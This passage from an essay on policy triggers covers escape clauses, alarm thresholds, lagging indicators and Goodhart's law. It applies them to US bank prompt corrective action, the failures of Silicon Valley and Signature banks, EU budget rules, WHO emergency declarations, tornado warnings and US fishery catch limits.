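### Convenient exits

Those who favour tight binding reply that governments will use exits whenever it suits them. The British Treasury may instruct the Bank of England on monetary policy for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances", but Mihov and Sibert point out that nobody can define these precisely. An opportunistic government can therefore claim that a milder downturn qualifies. In the numerical example, if a government can pass off a recession as a crisis and so cut the cost of overriding from 10 to 5, society would be better off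 with a rule that had no exit.

Lohmann's solution also requires the government to choose the cost accurately and people to believe that it will intervene in a crisis but not otherwise. A government with that much credibility would have less need for a rule.

Governments may also override a rule because they are short of money. In a model described in QuantEcon's *Accounting for Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, a government gives its central bank an inflation target but may later override it to raise revenue by creating money. Its decision depends on its debts, how urgently it wants to spend, and how strong the legal and political barriers are at the time. Japan's experience with a similar exit supports the critics. Japanese law prohibits borrowing to cover ordinary deficits, but legislators can suspend the ban by simple majority, and Arawatari and Ono report that they have used this power so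 often that the ban has little effect.

Mihov and Sibert suggest a way to get some flexibility without letting the government depart from its commitment. In their model, a committee of two central bankers with overlapping terms sets inflation. Some bankers always vote for zero inflation, while others prefer to respond to shocks. Flexible new members often vote for zero after a small shock, to gain a reputation for toughness that will be useful later. After a large shock, that reputation is less likely to justify doing nothing. The committee therefore tends to keep inflation low in normal times and respond in emergencies, and the government has no power it could abuse.

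### Evidence that would separate the two views

Both views predict more overrides in bad times, so finding them in recessions does little to show which view is right. A better test would compare overrides with a measure of the emergency that the government does not control. If governments facing similar shocks use exits more often before elections or when short of revenue, the critics are probably right. If they use them only after large shocks, regardless of when elections fall, exits are working as Lohmann intended.

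Researchers could also track whether rules survive shocks. If planned exits help rules survive, officials should return to the rule after using one, and they should abandon rules without exits more often after comparable shocks. A change in the majority required to suspend a rule would be especially informative, such as a legislature raising it from half to two-thirds. If governments had been using the exit for convenience, suspensions should become rarer and the rule should hold more often. If most suspensions had been responses to real emergencies, some governments would instead break the rule unlawfully or repeal it.

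Simple comparisons between rules with and without exits can mislead, because governments that expect trouble, or that never meant to comply, have more reason to include one. The best evidence would come from cases where an outside body imposed or removed an exit for reasons unrelated to the government's plans.

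## The cases that blame the measure or the cost

People who debate penalties and exits mostly assume that the trigger fires at the right moment, and they give little attention to who bears the cost of the response. The other two explanations start from these issues.

### Setting the threshold

A trigger resembles a weather warning, because it ties an action to an uncertain sign of harm. If it fires too often, people stop taking it seriously, and if it fires too rarely, the harm arrives first. Forecasters have a standard rule for balancing these errors, which is to act when

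p > A / L

where p is the probability of harm, A is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting would avert. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who each lose an hour's work worth $10 pay $60 to answer a cry of "wolf", and an attack costs them three sheep at $200 each, or $600. The boy should therefore call for help whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent, even though as many as 90 percent of his calls might then be false alarms.

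Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a hazard, such as a freezing day, that strikes one day in 30 and causes a loss ten times the cost of protection. The table below assumes a loss of $10,000 for each unprotected freezing day and a cost of $1,000 for each day of protection. Only the threshold changes, while the quality of the forecast stays the same.

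| Protect when the chance of frost exceeds | Days of needless protection a month | Share of frosts missed | Average monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (every day) | 29 | 0% | $30,000 |
| 4% | 6.0 | 28% | $9,500 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 52% | $8,100 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 84% | $9,100 |
| Never protect | 0 | 100% | $10,000 |

The 10 percent threshold costs the least, as the formula predicts, but more than four in five of its warnings are false and it misses about half the frosts. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both would take a better forecast.

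Stephenson finds that a user who wants to limit the worst total losses should accept false alarms on 23 percent of frost-free days, rather than the 8 percent that gives the lowest average cost. False alarms are harder to justify when the hazard is very rare. If it struck one day in 1,000 and the costs stayed the same, a system that caught half the events could give a false alarm on no more than about one ordinary day in 220. With more false alarms than that, never acting would be cheaper on average.

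False alarms also make people less willing to comply. Roulston and Smith assume that the share of people who act on a warning equals the probability threshold for issuing it, so 30 percent of people act when the threshold is 30 percent. If acting costs little, the best threshold then rises to about 58 percent, close to the 60 percent that the UK's Met Office was using for early warnings of severe weather. This calculation assumes that forecasts of every probability are equally common. Where confident forecasts are rare and people tolerate few false alarms, raising the threshold reduces the average cost by less than 5 percent. Still, the model suggests that overrides can result from past false alarms as well as from weak penalties. For example, a town council may well doubt a drought reading if it has already cut water deliveries for three droughts that never came.

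### Late indicators

An accurate indicator can still fire too late. Suppose a danger doubles every seven days and the indicator shows its level 14 days ago. The danger doubles twice in that time, so it is already at four times the threshold when the trigger fires. In general,

true level = threshold × 2^(lag / doubling time)

If the response needs another week to take effect, the danger reaches eight times the threshold. Officials could allow for the 14-day lag by setting the threshold at a quarter of the level at which they want to act. But the right correction depends on how fast the danger grows, which they may not know in advance. The same lag multiplies the danger by 16 if it doubles every three and a half days, but adds only about 3 percent if it doubles once a year.

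The alternative is to replace a lagging indicator, which changes after the harm occurs, with a leading one, which changes before it. But early signs are usually less certain, so officials who want more time to respond must often accept more false alarms.

### Goodhart's law

Using an indicator in a rule can also make it less reliable. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people try to use it to control events. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law is about real regularities rather than coincidences. A regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when researchers collected the data.

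Goodhart's law came out of British monetary policy. According to the essay *goodhart as epistemologist*, the money supply seemed to have a fairly stable relationship with prices and economic activity, which broke down once the authorities began to target it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which pushing harder on a metric becomes useless or harmful.

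In the drought example, the utility could pump groundwater into the reservoir whenever the level approached 40 percent. The gauge would still be accurate, but the reading would no longer reflect how much water the district had left. A heavier penalty could make this worse by giving the utility more reason to keep the reading above the threshold. People who blame the measure therefore doubt that tighter binding helps unless someone also checks the indicator against other evidence.

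### Testing a rule in simulation

Fisheries scientists look for such faults before anyone adopts a rule, using a method called management strategy evaluation. Older assessments projected a stock's future under a fixed policy, such as a constant quota. The newer method, as the California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Guidance for Conducting Management Strategy Evaluation* explains, also simulates the collection of data and feeds the resulting advice back into the stock. A typical simulation repeats four steps:

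1. The scientists start with a model stock whose true size they know.
2. The program generates survey data from that stock, with realistic errors.
3. The proposed rule converts the data into a catch limit.
4. Simulated boats take the catch, the stock grows or shrinks, and the next year begins.

The scientists run this for many versions of the stock, some more productive than others, and compare rules by results such as the average catch and how often the stock becomes dangerously small.

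In an invented example, a simulated fish stock starts at 60 percent of its unfished size and loses five percentage points a year, and the rule cuts the catch when a yearly survey shows less than 40 percent. If the surveys are accurate and immediate, the rule triggers when the stock is at 35 percent. If they read a quarter too high and take two years to reach managers, it triggers at 20 percent. After seeing this in the simulation, scientists can raise the threshold or reject the survey before any real fish are at risk.

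The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC), the intergovernmental body that manages tuna fishing in that ocean, usually uses such simulations to develop its catch rules. It has rules for skipjack tuna, bigeye tuna and swordfish. According to the IOTC's *Fishery Management*, these rules specify when managers must act and what they must do at particular "trigger" reference points.

Punt (2014), a guide to best practice, identifies the difficult parts as defining the objectives and the uncertainties, judging how plausible each scenario is, and working with decision-makers to interpret and apply the results. Critics who blame the cost would expect trouble with the last of these. In a basic simulation, the boats catch what the rule allows, but in practice a minister facing angry boat owners may allow more.

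### Who pays

On this view, a trigger's design matters much less than who loses when it fires. Suppose the town's water cuts would cost ten large farms $500,000 each this summer, or $5 million. The saved water would spare 60,000 residents a loss of $200 each next year, or $12 million. The cuts are clearly worthwhile for the town as a whole. But each farmer has good reason to hire a lawyer and visit every councillor, while few residents would spend an evening at a council meeting over $200.

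Suppose this pressure leads councillors to give a dollar of the residents' later benefit a fifth of the weight of a dollar that farmers lose now. In the compliance condition, where officials carry out the response only if C ≤ P + B, they see a cost (in millions of dollars) of

C = 5 − 0.2 × 12 = 2.6

The councillors will override the trigger unless the penalty and the value of being believed are together worth at least $2.6 million to them. Councillors who weighed everyone equally would put C at 5 − 12 = −7 and would make the cuts even without a penalty.

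Compensating the losers can be as effective as a penalty. If the town charges residents about $67 each and pays the farms $4 million in compensation, the farms lose only $1 million and the residents gain $8 million after the charge. C falls to 1 − 0.2 × 8 = −0.6, and even the biased council complies. The payment doesn't change the decision for impartial councillors, because it only moves money from one group to another. Comparing triggers with and without compensation should therefore help show whether officials resist them because of the total cost or because of complaints from particular losers.

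Research on public debt includes several versions of this argument. *Do fiscal rules matter?* (Brändle and Elsener, 2024), a survey of research on budget rules, describes a "common pool" problem, in which interest groups win spending for themselves that all taxpayers fund. After a shock, parties may also delay necessary cuts while they fight over whose supporters will bear them. Today's voters can also leave the debt to later generations, who have no vote.

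### Rules as reflections of preferences

If politics decides the outcome, a rule may only reflect what its makers already wanted. Voters who dislike debt may elect frugal governments and also support a deficit limit. Their country will then have both a rule and small deficits, even if the rule has no effect. Potrafke (2023), in *The economic consequences of fiscal rules*, adds that deficits can also influence whether a government adopts a rule. Some governments adopt limits because their deficits are large, and others because their deficits are small and the limits will be easy to meet.

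In *Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?*, Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter (2018) statistically compared the results of 30 studies (a meta-analysis) to test how much of the apparent effect survives these objections. Taken at face value, the studies suggested that rules restrain budgets. Brändle and Elsener report the estimated effect as a deficit smaller by 1.2 to 1.5 percent of GDP, but Heinemann and colleagues call their evidence on its size only suggestive, because it comes from a small group of comparable studies.

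After correcting for two biases, Heinemann and colleagues no longer found a statistically significant effect. Studies that ignored why governments adopt rules had overestimated the effect, and studies that found an effect were more likely to be published (publication bias). Rules may still have an effect, but the average result in the literature is weak evidence for one.

Later work supports part of the sceptics' case. Caselli and Reynaud (2019), in *Do Fiscal Rules Cause Better Fiscal Balances?*, studied 142 countries from 1985 to 2015. They used the spread of rules among neighbouring countries to isolate adoptions driven more by imitation and peer pressure than by a government's own finances. The link between having a rule and running smaller deficits then disappeared. But design still seemed to matter. Brändle and Elsener report that, in the same study, moving from a relatively weak design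 to a better one improved the budget balance by up to 0.6 percent of GDP.

The timing of adoption matters too. The World Bank's *Five findings on fiscal rules in EMDEs* (2026) reports that budget balances in emerging market and developing economies improve by a total of 1.4 percentage points of GDP on average in the five years after they adopt a fiscal rule. Across a sample that also includes advanced economies, rules adopted in strong economic conditions bring lasting improvements, while those adopted in weak conditions often do no better than having no rule. The World Bank suggests that governments in weak conditions may rush rules through under pressure. Someone who blames the cost could reply that a rule is easier to keep if complying takes little sacrifice in its first years.

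Rules imposed from outside provide a better test, because the governments they bind did not choose them. In 1999 Italy's central government imposed budget rules on municipalities, and in 2001 it relaxed them for those with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. Potrafke, whose survey had funding from an advocacy group, describes a study by Grembi and colleagues that compared towns just below and just above that size, before and after the change. Deficits rose by around 30 percent over four years where the rules had been relaxed. Different preferences cannot easily explain the rise, since towns on either side of the line should have had similar voters. The result suggests that a rule can restrain officials who would have preferred to spend more, though it may not apply to national governments, which have no central government above them.

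### Where the four explanations part

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of overrides. If binding is too weak, officials should override a trigger whenever breaking it is cheap, and if the rule is too rigid, mainly after events its writers did not foresee. If the measure is at fault, overrides should follow false alarms, and some triggers should fire only after the harm is done. If the burden is the problem, overrides should be most common where the losers are few and well organized, even in calm years. The explanations also disagree about which changes would help:

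| Change to the trigger | Weak binding | Excess rigidity | Bad measure | Burden on powerful people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, more accurate indicator | Little effect | Little effect | Trigger holds more often and fires in time | Little effect |
| Independent body makes the determination | Holds more often | Little effect | Helps only if the body can look beyond the indicator | Losers turn to blocking the response |
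| Heavier penalty for breach | Holds more often | Officials abandon the rule sooner | More manipulation of the indicator | Losers lobby to remove the penalty |
| Compensation for the losers | Little effect if the total cost is unchanged | Little effect | Little effect | Holds much more often |
| More public attention | Holds more often | Officials follow the rule even when it does harm | Little effect | Holds more often if those who benefit take notice |
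| Clear escape clause | More overrides in ordinary times | Fewer unlawful overrides, and the rule survives | Little effect | Officials use it when powerful people would lose |

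## Late signals and false alarms

Prompt corrective action, the tripwire system that Congress adopted in 1991, uses a bank's capital as its only indicator. It had its first serious test after 2007, when hundreds of banks failed at great cost to the insurance fund. Supervisors may have lacked the will to act, or capital may have fallen too late for action to help. False alarms also matter if they make officials and the public slower to respond the next time.

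### How prompt corrective action works

Supervisors sort every insured bank into one of five categories. The table shows the current ratios for banks that the Federal Reserve supervises, taken from *Capital measures and capital category definitions* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
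| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

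The first three ratios compare capital with the bank's risk-weighted assets, so a business loan counts for more than a government bond. Common equity is the strictest definition of capital and total capital is the loosest. The leverage ratio compares Tier 1 capital with the bank's unweighted assets. The largest banks must also meet a supplementary ratio.

A bank counts as well capitalized or adequately capitalized only if it passes every test for that category. For example, a bank with 9 percent total capital, 7 percent Tier 1 capital and 6 percent common equity is still undercapitalized if its leverage ratio is 3.5 percent.

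Under the U.S. Code, the required response becomes harsher as capital falls:

- An undercapitalized bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days. Until the supervisor accepts the plan, the bank generally can't grow, open branches or buy other companies.
- If a bank is significantly undercapitalized, the supervisor must take at least one stronger measure, such as making it sell shares, merge, shrink or dismiss its managers. Senior executives can't receive bonuses without the supervisor's permission.
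- If a bank is critically undercapitalized, the supervisor must generally close it within 90 days by appointing a receiver.

In the last case, the supervisor can choose something other than closure only if it documents why the alternative would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees. That decision lapses after 90 days unless the supervisor renews it. If the bank's capital is still critically low about a year after it first fell that far, closure becomes mandatory. The only exception is for a solvent bank with improving finances, and the heads of both agencies must certify that they don't expect it to fail.

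### The test after 2007

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) examined how the system performed from January 2006 to September 2010. In that time 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories, and 270 of them failed, each at a cost to the insurance fund. Another 25 banks failed without first falling into those categories. Of the 299 banks that fell into them but did not fail, 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks at the end of the period, and only 30 were open and reasonably healthy. The rest had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund.

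The process seems to have saved very little. The median loss to the fund was 27.7 percent of assets for failed banks that had gone through it and 29.1 percent for those that had not. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO put the saving at 1 to 3 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Kupiec (2016), in *Fixing prompt corrective action*, cites studies that found a higher average loss rate than before the system existed, though that comparison also reflects the severity of the crisis.

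Much of this fits the view that the indicator was at fault. Capital falls only when a bank records its losses, and by then its borrowers may have been missing payments for a year or more. In early 2007, bad loans were 1.3 percent of assets at the banks that would later fail and 0.6 percent at comparable healthy banks. A year later the figures were 4.5 percent and 1.3 percent. Once capital fell, it fell fast. Nearly half the failed banks had been undercapitalized for no more than two quarters before failing. Of the banks that entered the process and failed, two-fifths were already in one of the two lowest categories when regulators took the first action under it.

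But supervisors had other indicators that gave plenty of warning. GAO looked at 252 of the failed banks and found that 82.5 percent had been on a supervisor's watch list in the two years before they failed. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Supervisors could have used their ordinary powers during those months, but they did so unevenly. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no enforcement action until the last 180 days, and 28 percent faced none until the last 90.

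Both sides can use these figures. If supervisors knew of trouble almost two years ahead and often did little, a faster signal might not have changed their behaviour. But the law left these early steps to their discretion, and they might have acted sooner if the watch list had imposed the same duties as low capital. Among banks that failed after June 2009, the share that faced no enforcement action until their last 180 days fell to 22 percent. The capital thresholds had not changed, so the improvement suggests that supervisors' attention mattered. However, these banks may have spent longer in trouble, which would have given supervisors more time to act.

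### The cost of an earlier trigger

GAO's watch-list figure covers only banks that failed, so it doesn't show how many listed banks recovered. The FDIC's list of problem banks gives a rough idea. It had 702 banks at the end of 2009, and 157 banks failed in 2010. Even if all 157 were on the list, more than three-quarters of the listed banks did not fail that year.

GAO also built a statistical model that used earnings, bad loans, liquidity and reliance on unstable funding as well as capital. In early 2008, the model gave banks that would later fail without entering the process an average chance of failing within a year of about 20 percent, compared with about 3 percent for healthy banks. A score of 20 percent is a useful warning, but if the model is accurate, four out of five banks with that score will still be open a year later.

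Whether that is good enough depends on what the trigger requires. By the forecasters' rule, a 20 percent risk justifies any measure that costs less than a fifth of the loss it would prevent. The 25 banks that bypassed the process cost the fund an average of $443 million each, so intervention costing up to about $89 million per bank would have paid for itself, assuming it prevented the whole loss. Stopping dividends or limiting growth might pass that test, but closing five banks to catch one failure probably would not. An early trigger therefore works best with a mild response, followed by harsher ones only if better evidence supports them.

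The supervisors defended the existing system to GAO, saying it was not designed for a collapse as steep as that of 2007 and 2008, when troubled banks could hardly raise new capital. They argued that it still helped in several ways. Banks held extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, state officials under pressure to keep a bank open had a legal reason to close it, and the 90 days gave the FDIC time to find buyers and get higher bids. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve also objected that the study covered an unusually bad period, but GAO replied that such a system matters most in bad periods.

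Some critics thought people were blaming the measure too much. Karen Petrou, a financial consultant, told American Banker in 2011 that supervisors had failed to do what was needed "even where capital was blinking red".

Congress had tried to supply other indicators. The 1991 act also called for standards on asset quality and earnings, which were at first supposed to be numerical. In 1994 Congress gave supervisors wide freedom over whether and how to use them, and GAO concluded that this left supervisors with about as much discretion as they had before 1991. Supervisors also tried in the 1990s to write a rule about banks that lend too heavily to one sector, but they couldn't find a reliable enough measure. Commercial property loans later made up 59 percent of lending at the banks that failed, compared with 39 percent at their healthy peers.

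### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is perhaps the clearest case of a capital trigger that gave no signal. The bank's assets grew from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. Because the bank classed most of these bonds as held to maturity, accounting rules let it leave their losses out of its capital. According to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), those unrecorded losses reached $15.2 billion by the end of 2022, when the bank's capital was $15.5 billion.

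But the bank looked strong by the official ratios. Its parent company's common equity was 12 percent of risk-weighted assets, above the average for banks of similar size. On March 8 the parent announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Depositors asked for $42 billion the next day and another $100 billion the day after. The state regulator closed the bank on March 10, before prompt corrective action had been triggered.

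An alternative trigger based on liquidity, the ability to meet withdrawals, would have worked only if supervisors had judged the bank's liquidity correctly. Examiners rated it 1, the best possible, in every full report from 2019 to 2021, and did not lower it until August 2022, when they gave it a 2, which is still satisfactory. A trigger tied to that rating would not have fired. Yet the same supervisors had told the bank in 2021 that the way it managed liquidity risk was below their expectations. They began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later.

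Signature Bank in New York failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, and its case is clearer evidence of a failure to act. GAO reported in 2024 that the FDIC had first criticized the bank's liquidity planning in 2018 and had lowered its liquidity rating to 3, which is unsatisfactory, in the 2019 examination cycle. Some of the 2018 criticisms were still unresolved in 2023. The FDIC issued an enforcement action the day before the bank failed. A mandatory trigger tied to the liquidity rating would have fired about three years earlier.

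Reviewers disagree about why supervisors held back. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded in its own review that its supervisors had not done enough when they found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank. It also described a policy shift after 2019 towards reducing the burden on banks and requiring more proof from supervisors. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the inspector general did not blame a less assertive culture. If policy had raised the standard of proof, supervisors held back partly because of the rules and not only because they lacked nerve.

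GAO had asked supervisors in 2011 to consider triggers based on something other than capital. The supervisors set up a working group and decided not to recommend any to Congress. FDIC officials later told GAO that such triggers would cost little to introduce and would help banks avoid some past mistakes. But they worried that the next crisis might have different causes, and that the public might see the triggers as limits on lending. In 2024 GAO took the proposal to Congress directly. According to GAO, Congress had not acted by February 2026, and in August 2026 the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its procedures for moving from criticism to enforcement.

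The FDIC did adopt a simpler trigger, based on time, in August 2023. If a bank has not corrected a serious problem by the end of an examination cycle, examiners must consider enforcement, and those who decide against it must justify the decision in writing. Under this rule, examiners would have had to consider enforcement at Signature Bank as early as 2019. The FDIC told GAO it planned to go further and expect examiners to escalate such cases.

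A newer rule may work against early action. In August 2026 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, defined an "unsafe or unsound practice", the legal ground for many enforcement actions, effective November 2. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), the practice must be contrary to prudent standards and must have caused material financial harm, be likely to cause it, or present a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. The OCC (2026) says it puts material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation.

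Many early criticisms of Silicon Valley Bank were about gaps in its stress tests and contingency plans, and examiners might have struggled in 2021 to show that these gaps were likely to cause material harm. Supporters of the rule could answer that the bank's real danger was a large financial loss, which is what the rule focuses on. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

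### False safety in European deficits

Europe's budget rules provide a partial test of GAO's proposal, because the European Union did add an earlier indicator. A government's deficit shrinks automatically in a boom, as tax revenue rises and fewer people claim benefits. In 2007, the last year before the financial crisis reached Europe, more than 80 percent of member states complied with the deficit and debt rules, but this apparent safety disappeared once the recession came. Far fewer would have passed a test of their budget balance adjusted for the boom, and only a few had spending that was growing no faster than the economy could sustain.

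In 2011 the EU therefore added a limit on spending growth, a measure that a boom alone doesn't improve. Yet the pattern returned in the years before the 2020 pandemic. Compliance with the deficit and debt rules improved while compliance with the spending and adjusted-balance rules got worse. This time the better indicators were in force and gave a warning. But the Commission and the Council had wide discretion in judging compliance, and the healthy deficit figures gave them an excuse to be lenient.

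A better measure made the problem visible sooner, and governments still didn't correct it, which is some evidence that weak will was to blame. However, the EU had kept the old indicators alongside the new one, so officials could choose the one that required less of them. The outcome might have been different if the spending rule had replaced the deficit rule.

### Influenza and Ebola

Critics have faulted the World Health Organization (WHO) for both late signals and false alarms. Under the International Health Regulations, its director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern after hearing from a committee of experts. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated response, but the regulations set no numerical threshold.

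The WHO made its first such declaration in April 2009, for a new strain of H1N1 influenza, and in June it declared a pandemic. The pandemic declaration came from a separate scale of six phases, which measured how widely a virus had spread but not how severe it was. Some governments had contracts to buy vaccine that took effect when the WHO reached the top phase. The illness was mild for most patients, and governments were left with vaccine they didn't need. Cohen and Carter (2010) reported in the *BMJ* investigation *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* that experts who had advised the WHO on pandemic planning had also done paid work for drug companies. In 2011, a review committee under Harvey Fineberg found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decision, but it criticized the phases for being complex and leaving out severity.

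It is debatable whether this was a false alarm. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but Dawood and colleagues (2012) later estimated that the virus killed about 284,000 people in its first year, most of them under 65. The virus had spread as the phases described, but many people had understood "pandemic" to mean something much deadlier.

Five years later, the WHO was late to declare an emergency over Ebola. Guinea's outbreak became public in March 2014, and in June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control. The WHO did not declare an emergency until August 8, after 1,711 reported cases and 932 deaths. The epidemic eventually caused more than 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking concluded in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable.

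The criticism over influenza may have made officials more cautious about Ebola, as the theory of false alarms would predict. But internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 suggest that officials also feared a declaration would anger the affected governments, damage their economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. These worries were about the harm the response might do, and they would have applied even if the WHO had never declared an influenza pandemic. The information was also available well before August, so a late signal explains little of the last two months of delay.

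Stocking's panel recommended an intermediate level of alert, so that the WHO could raise concern before declaring a full emergency. Member states later added a level above the existing emergency, called a "pandemic emergency", through amendments that took effect for most countries on September 19, 2025. Declaring one requires a communicable disease that has spread widely or is at high risk of doing so, exceeds or may exceed the capacity of health systems, and causes or threatens substantial social and economic disruption.

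A higher tier helps with the problem of 2009, because the WHO can declare an emergency without implying the worst. It helps less with the problem of 2014, because officials who fear the consequences of the first declaration still have to make it, with no milder step to take beforehand.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

The best evidence on warning fatigue comes from tornadoes, because the United States issues many tornado warnings and about three-quarters are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates, controlling for tornado strength and other influences on casualties. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. However,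 they could not observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

Surveys of people's behaviour have produced conflicting results on whether people respond less to tornado warnings where false alarms are more common. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found that neither the county's false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter. Their respondents thought warnings were more accurate than they are, and those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Both studies found little connection between the actual false-alarm rate and what people believed it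 to be, which makes it harder to explain how false alarms would change behaviour.

Laboratory experiments can control the false-alarm rate directly. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn asked participants to decide each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salt unnecessarily. Participants made worse decisions when false alarms were very common or very rare. A modest reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

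The studies suggest that warning fatigue exists but is weaker and less regular than the fable implies. The people in them were protecting themselves, at little sacrifice. An official who closes a bank or declares an emergency puts the burden on others and may be blamed for a false alarm, so the effect on officials could be larger. The experiment's result on probabilities is still encouraging for designers of triggers, because publishing the chance of harm is much easier than building a more accurate indicator.

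### Telling a late signal from a late response

The simplest test is to divide the delay into two parts, from the start of the trouble to the first clear warning and from that warning to action. If most of the delay comes before the warning, the indicator is at fault. At Signature Bank nearly all of the delay came after the warning, while at Silicon Valley Bank the supervisors' own ratings were also slow to change. To judge the officials fairly, researchers would also have to measure the delays for warnings that proved to be false alarms. Waiting 631 days looks negligent if nearly every bank on the watch list fails, but much less so if most recover.

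Examination schedules could provide better evidence on whether earlier signals help. Examiners visit banks at intervals, so they reach some soon after trouble begins and others many months later, largely by chance. Earlier signals are valuable if the banks visited early failed less often or cost the insurance fund much less when they failed. But if timing made no difference because supervisors waited for capital to fall anyway, a better indicator alone would not help.

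Congress could settle more of the question by making a noncapital trigger mandatory for some banks first, such as those above a certain size. Researchers could then compare banks just above and just below the cutoff to see whether supervisors acted sooner, whether losses fell, and how many healthy banks faced restrictions they didn't need. If supervisors found reasons to waive the new trigger too, the problem would lie more with the supervisors than with the measure.

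## Who decides that the trigger has fired

Supporters of tight binding, and some advocates of flexible standards, want an independent judge to decide whether the trigger has fired, instead of the officials who must act if it has. People disagree about whether such a judge makes a trigger hold more often, or whether governments mostly appoint one when they already intend to comply.

The compliance condition shows how a judge could help. An official who controls the determination can deny that the indicator has crossed the threshold, and pays for the breach only if someone exposes the denial. If the chance of exposure is q, the official will act only if

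C ≤ q(P + B)

In the earlier bank example, the patient supervisor closed the failing bank because closing it meant an extra loss of 20, while losing the owners' trust would have meant a loss of 90. Suppose the supervisor can instead call the bank sound, with a 20 percent chance that anyone finds out. The expected loss from doing so is 0.2 × 90 = 18, which is less than 20, so the supervisor keeps the bank open.

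An independent judge raises q towards 1, which in this example changes the decision when the response costs more than 18 but no more than 90. At 18 or less the supervisor would act anyway, and above 90, as in the crisis where closure cost 120, the supervisor would openly refuse. Governments that expect compliance to cost little also give up the least by appointing a judge, so a simple comparison of governments with and without one will overstate how much restraint the judge adds.

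### Four kinds of independence

A judge can be independent in some respects and not in others. In the drought example, the hydrologist could have any of these:

- Independence of data: the hydrologist reads a gauge that the utility cannot adjust, and does not rely on the utility's own figures.
- Independence of judgement: the hydrologist decides what the reading means, and nobody can edit or delay the finding.
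- Independence of appointment: someone other than the council or the utility hires, pays and can dismiss the hydrologist.
- Independent power to act: the finding starts the water cuts without a vote by the council.

The drought rule relies on the town's hydrologist, who works for the utility and so is not independently appointed. The outside assessors whom some AI developers now admit also differ from one another in respects such as how independently they are appointed.

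### The American ceiling on catches

US fisheries law gives scientists an unusual amount of power. Eight regional councils and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) manage fishing in federal waters, and many council members would bear the cost of a lower catch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2026), the voting members are state and federal officials and people whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints from lists that state governors draw up. A governor's nominees for the Gulf council must include at least one person each from commercial, recreational and charter fishing.

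Since Congress amended the law in 2006, a council may not set a catch limit above the level that its scientific committee or a peer-review process recommends. NOAA Fisheries' *Setting an Annual Catch Limit* describes the steps, which are shown here with invented figures for one stock:

1. Overfishing limit, 10,000 tonnes. The council calculates the catch that corresponds to the stock's maximum sustainable yield, the largest average catch it can support over the long term.
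2. Acceptable biological catch, 8,500 tonnes. The scientific committee lowers the first figure to allow for scientific uncertainty, such as an out-of-date assessment of the stock.
3. Annual catch limit, 8,500 tonnes or less. The council chooses this figure and often sets it equal to the committee's.
4. Annual catch target, 8,000 tonnes. The council may add this lower figure in case boats report their catches late or inaccurately.

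The council can set its limit below the committee's figure but not above it. The Secretary of Commerce must still approve the limit, and the council decides what happens if boats exceed it. Stocks under international agreements and species that live for less than a year are exempt.

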